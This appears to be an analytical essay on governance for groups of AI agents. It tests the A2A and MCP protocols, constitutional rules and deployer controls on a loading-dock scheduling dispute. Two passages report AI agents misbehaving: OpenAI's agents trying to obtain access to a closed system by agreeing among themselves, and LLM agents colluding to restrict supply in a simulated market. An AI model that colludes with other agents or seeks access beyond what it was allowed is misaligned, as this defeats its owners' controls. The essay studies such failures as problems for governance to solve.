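The rating for human escalation seems too harsh. An A2A agent can pause a task in a state called "auth required". AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that won't restart a payments system until it has approval. An MCP tool can ask a user to confirm an action before it deletes data. Kang and Diponegoro dismiss the MCP feature as a request for user input, since no rule sends a group's decision to a person when, say, the risk is high. That is a good reason to withhold full marks, but they give partial marks to protocols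 that meet only part of a requirement, and these features arguably do that.

Neither feature guarantees human judgement. An A2A request goes to the program that assigned the task, which may be another agent. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "auth required" as a need for authentication, which could mean just supplying a password.

Kang and Diponegoro also describe A2A's Traceability extension as little more than labels that link related events. According to Google's *A2A Extensions*, the extension records each tool and agent that took part in a task, with one agent's record nested inside another's. These records would help the dock's users find out which agent moved a booking, but not whether that agent had the right to move it.

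Finally, Kang and Diponegoro date A2A's extension mechanism to May 2026, but the A2A Project had documented it by July 2025. They found no governance extension, and the earlier date strengthens one of their arguments because developers had had nearly a year to write one. It also makes their forecast that extensions could narrow the gap within six to twelve months look optimistic.

### Two trucks and one slot

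Alder has booked the dock for 10:00, but its refrigerated truck arrives at 10:30. Birch's truck arrives on time for its 10:30 booking, and Cedar's is due at 11:00. Each takes half an hour to unload. The booking rules don't mention late arrivals. A half-hour wait costs Alder $100, Birch $40 and Cedar $30. The most plausible unloading orders compare as follows.

| Unloading order | Alder's cost | Birch's cost | Cedar's cost | Total |
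|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, Cedar, Alder | $200 | 0 | 0 | $200 |
| Birch, Alder, Cedar | $100 | 0 | $30 | $130 |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | 0 | $40 | $30 | $70 |

A2A can carry nearly everything the agents might need to send each other. Alder's agent can report the delay, ask Birch's agent to swap and offer it money, and Birch's agent can refuse. The booking agent can check the calendar through MCP and pause for an answer. The agents could put ballots in A2A messages, but the receiving software couldn't count them unless the companies had agreed on a format and a voting rule.

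The protocols don't specify who gets to decide. If all three companies vote and the majority wins, Birch and Cedar can choose the first order, in which neither of them waits and the total cost is highest. If only the two companies claiming the slot vote, they tie. They could also agree, without asking Cedar, on a swap that makes Cedar wait. A standard message would let Cedar object, but the companies would still need a rule on whether an objection stops the swap.

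Calling a human or appealing raises the same problem. Alder's and Birch's managers have no authority over each other's trucks. Nobody has the residual control right over the dock, so there is no one to appeal to.

Alder could pay Birch $40 and Cedar $30 to go first and still be $130 better off than if it went last. But Birch might hold out for $150, and the companies may not want late trucks to buy their way to the front.

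### Adding more messages

Kang and Diponegoro want a new layer of governance messages above the existing protocols. They sketch one for each requirement, using the example of five agents that must decide whether a system design complies with regulations:

- One message admits a security reviewer to the group as a sceptic.
- The reviewer challenges a claim that lacks evidence.
- The agents vote on a continuous scale, and the ballots stay sealed until all are in.
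- The final record preserves the reviewer's dissent and its reasons.
- If average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a vice-president.
- Every log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to an entry shows.

At the dock, these messages would save the companies from designing their own ballots and logs, but the companies would still have to choose the voting rule. If they required all three votes rather than two, the same messages could lead to a deadlock instead of Birch going first.

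Kang and Diponegoro think A2A could support this layer most easily, because its extensions can add new kinds of request and new task states. MCP fits less well, since each agent would have to act as both client and server. A2A's rules also limit what a vote could do. As AGNTCY notes, an extension "MUST NOT provide a way to bypass the agent's primary security controls". The dock agents therefore couldn't use an extension to vote themselves access to a system that its owner had closed to them. OpenAI's agents tried to get that kind of access by agreeing among themselves.

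*AGTP-COMPOSITION* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, points out a more basic gap. An MCP tool call doesn't show which agent sent it or on whose authority, and an A2A task looks the same as a request from a person. Since July, MCP requests have carried the client program's name and version, but these don't prove what the program is allowed to do. Before Birch's agent accepts $40 for its slot, it needs to know that Alder's agent is allowed to spend Alder's money. The draft proposes another protocol to carry this information.

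### A constitution for the dock

In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ali Ghoroghi of Cardiff University proposes settling the decision procedure first, through a constitution. This is a set of machine-readable rules that bind every agent in the system, regardless of who built the agent. The constitution governs how the group changes its ordinary rules and is harder to change than they are. Machinery separate from the agents enforces it.

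The dock's ordinary rules could set late fees and priorities, and any two companies could change them. A constitutional rule, which only all three together could change, might guarantee compensation to a company kept waiting by another's late truck. It might also cap what a late company pays, since otherwise Birch and Cedar could vote for a ruinous late fee if Alder was usually the late one. But requiring unanimity also lets one company block a change that the other two badly need. Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of changing each rule as a design choice, and says existing frameworks offer no theory of how to make that choice.

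On Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, which Ghoroghi adopts, the companies are also more likely to agree on what to do about late trucks while they all expect to have a late truck occasionally.

He also distinguishes enforcement, which punishes violations, from regimentation, which makes them impossible. A fine for jumping the queue is enforcement, while a barrier that opens only for the scheduled truck is regimentation. For buildings, he wants a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model, to block any command that breaks the rules. He accepts that the model can be wrong. A camera that misreads a number plate could lock out the right truck, so the dock would also need a way to appeal against the barrier.

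A constitution can't guarantee an efficient answer. Imagine that Cedar has no truck coming and Alder wants to buy Birch's slot, but neither knows what the slot is worth to the other. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when either side might value the slot more, no trading rule can do all of the following:

- give the slot to whichever company values it more, every time;
- run without outside money;
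- leave each company expecting to do at least as well as if it stayed out.

If each company's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400, then under the best rule without a subsidy, they trade only when Alder values the slot at least $100 more than Birch does. This rule loses about 16% of the possible gain on average. The companies would have to accept that loss, subsidise swaps or force some swaps on an unwilling party.

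### Controls that each deployer can impose

Official guidance mostly starts with what an organisation can do about its own agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments into tiers by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may operate under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. The researchers, from the Gradient Institute, wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which hasn't committed to acting on it.

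The dock belongs in the middle tier. Alder can stop its agent from spending more than $100 without approval, which Reid and colleagues would call a prevention control. A procedure for reversing a bad swap would be a recovery control. Both depend on what they call foundational controls, such as reliable identities and logs. But Alder can't impose any of these controls on Birch's agent or make Birch give up its slot.

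Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can act faster than people can review them, so a rule that sends every disputed slot to a manager could produce a backlog like Waymo's.

They list Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) among guidance for single agents. In it, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks deployers to limit an agent's powers in advance and set checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. If Alder and Birch both follow this advice, two managers will get a request at 10:30 and will still need a rule for what to do if they disagree.

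The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo, which grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, addresses systems with several owners. It recommends standard agent IDs, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance. These could push the companies to agree. An insurer might refuse to cover the dock until they had a rule for late trucks, though it might not care which rule they chose.

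### What researchers have tested

None of these proposals has much experimental support yet. Kang and Diponegoro report no tests of their messages. Ghoroghi sets out twelve research questions and plans to build a test environment for negotiations over energy retrofits. Reid and colleagues say their controls could "in principle" address each failure.

The best evidence concerns enforcement and comes from an experiment that Kang and Diponegoro cite. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which LLM agents could collude by restricting supply. They wrote a public list of permitted behaviour and penalties, which they call a governance graph, and had a separate program apply it. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Banning collusion in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference.

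That result supports Ghoroghi's view that the enforcer should be separate from the agents. But the researchers chose the rules, so they didn't test whether companies with conflicting interests could agree on any. The agents in Rehm's fishery chose their own laws, but they voted down most of the laws that might have prevented starvation.

### Whether to standardise now

Kang and Diponegoro consider the matter urgent because they expect software makers to build incompatible versions if no standard appears soon. But a standard adopted early can keep a poor rule in place. If a better rule for late trucks would save each company $80 a year and cost $50 to install, but worked only where every dock user had adopted it, no company would gain by switching alone. In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner described how an industry can stay with an inferior standard for this kind of reason,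 and they called the effect excess inertia.

Anyone writing voting rules for groups of agents now would also be largely guessing what the groups need, because there is little experience to build on. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to work together. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that their list comes from Western organisational theory, and a group that decides by consensus may not want votes at all.

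MCP and A2A show that young protocols can change. MCP's developers dropped sessions less than two years after its launch, and they are giving others at least twelve months to adapt before removing deprecated features. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including his own, is now wrong in its technical details. But those changes mostly made extra work for developers. A company that usually wins under a voting rule has a stronger reason to resist changing it.

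Early standards can also favour the companies that write them. After the merger with ACP, A2A's steering committee had representatives from Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM, all of which sell technology to other businesses. Companies that only use the dock, and drivers who wait there, had no representatives of their own.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and now hosts both protocols, argues that neutral governance keeps any single vendor from controlling a standard. It notes that A2A's supporters include direct competitors. But competitors can share interests, such as charging for every appeal, so neutral governance protects vendors from each other better than it protects everyone else.

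Waiting, however, lets others make the choice. While the IETF's members were still arguing about AI preferences for websites, several of the largest AI companies announced a signal of their own. If nobody writes a standard for shared docks, the default settings of the most popular booking software will probably become the rule.

A narrower standard could define how an agent objects or calls a person, and leave quorums and priorities to each group. Its designers would still have to decide what happens when a group leaves a setting blank. If the default treats silence as consent, Alder and Birch can move Cedar's slot while Cedar's agent is offline.
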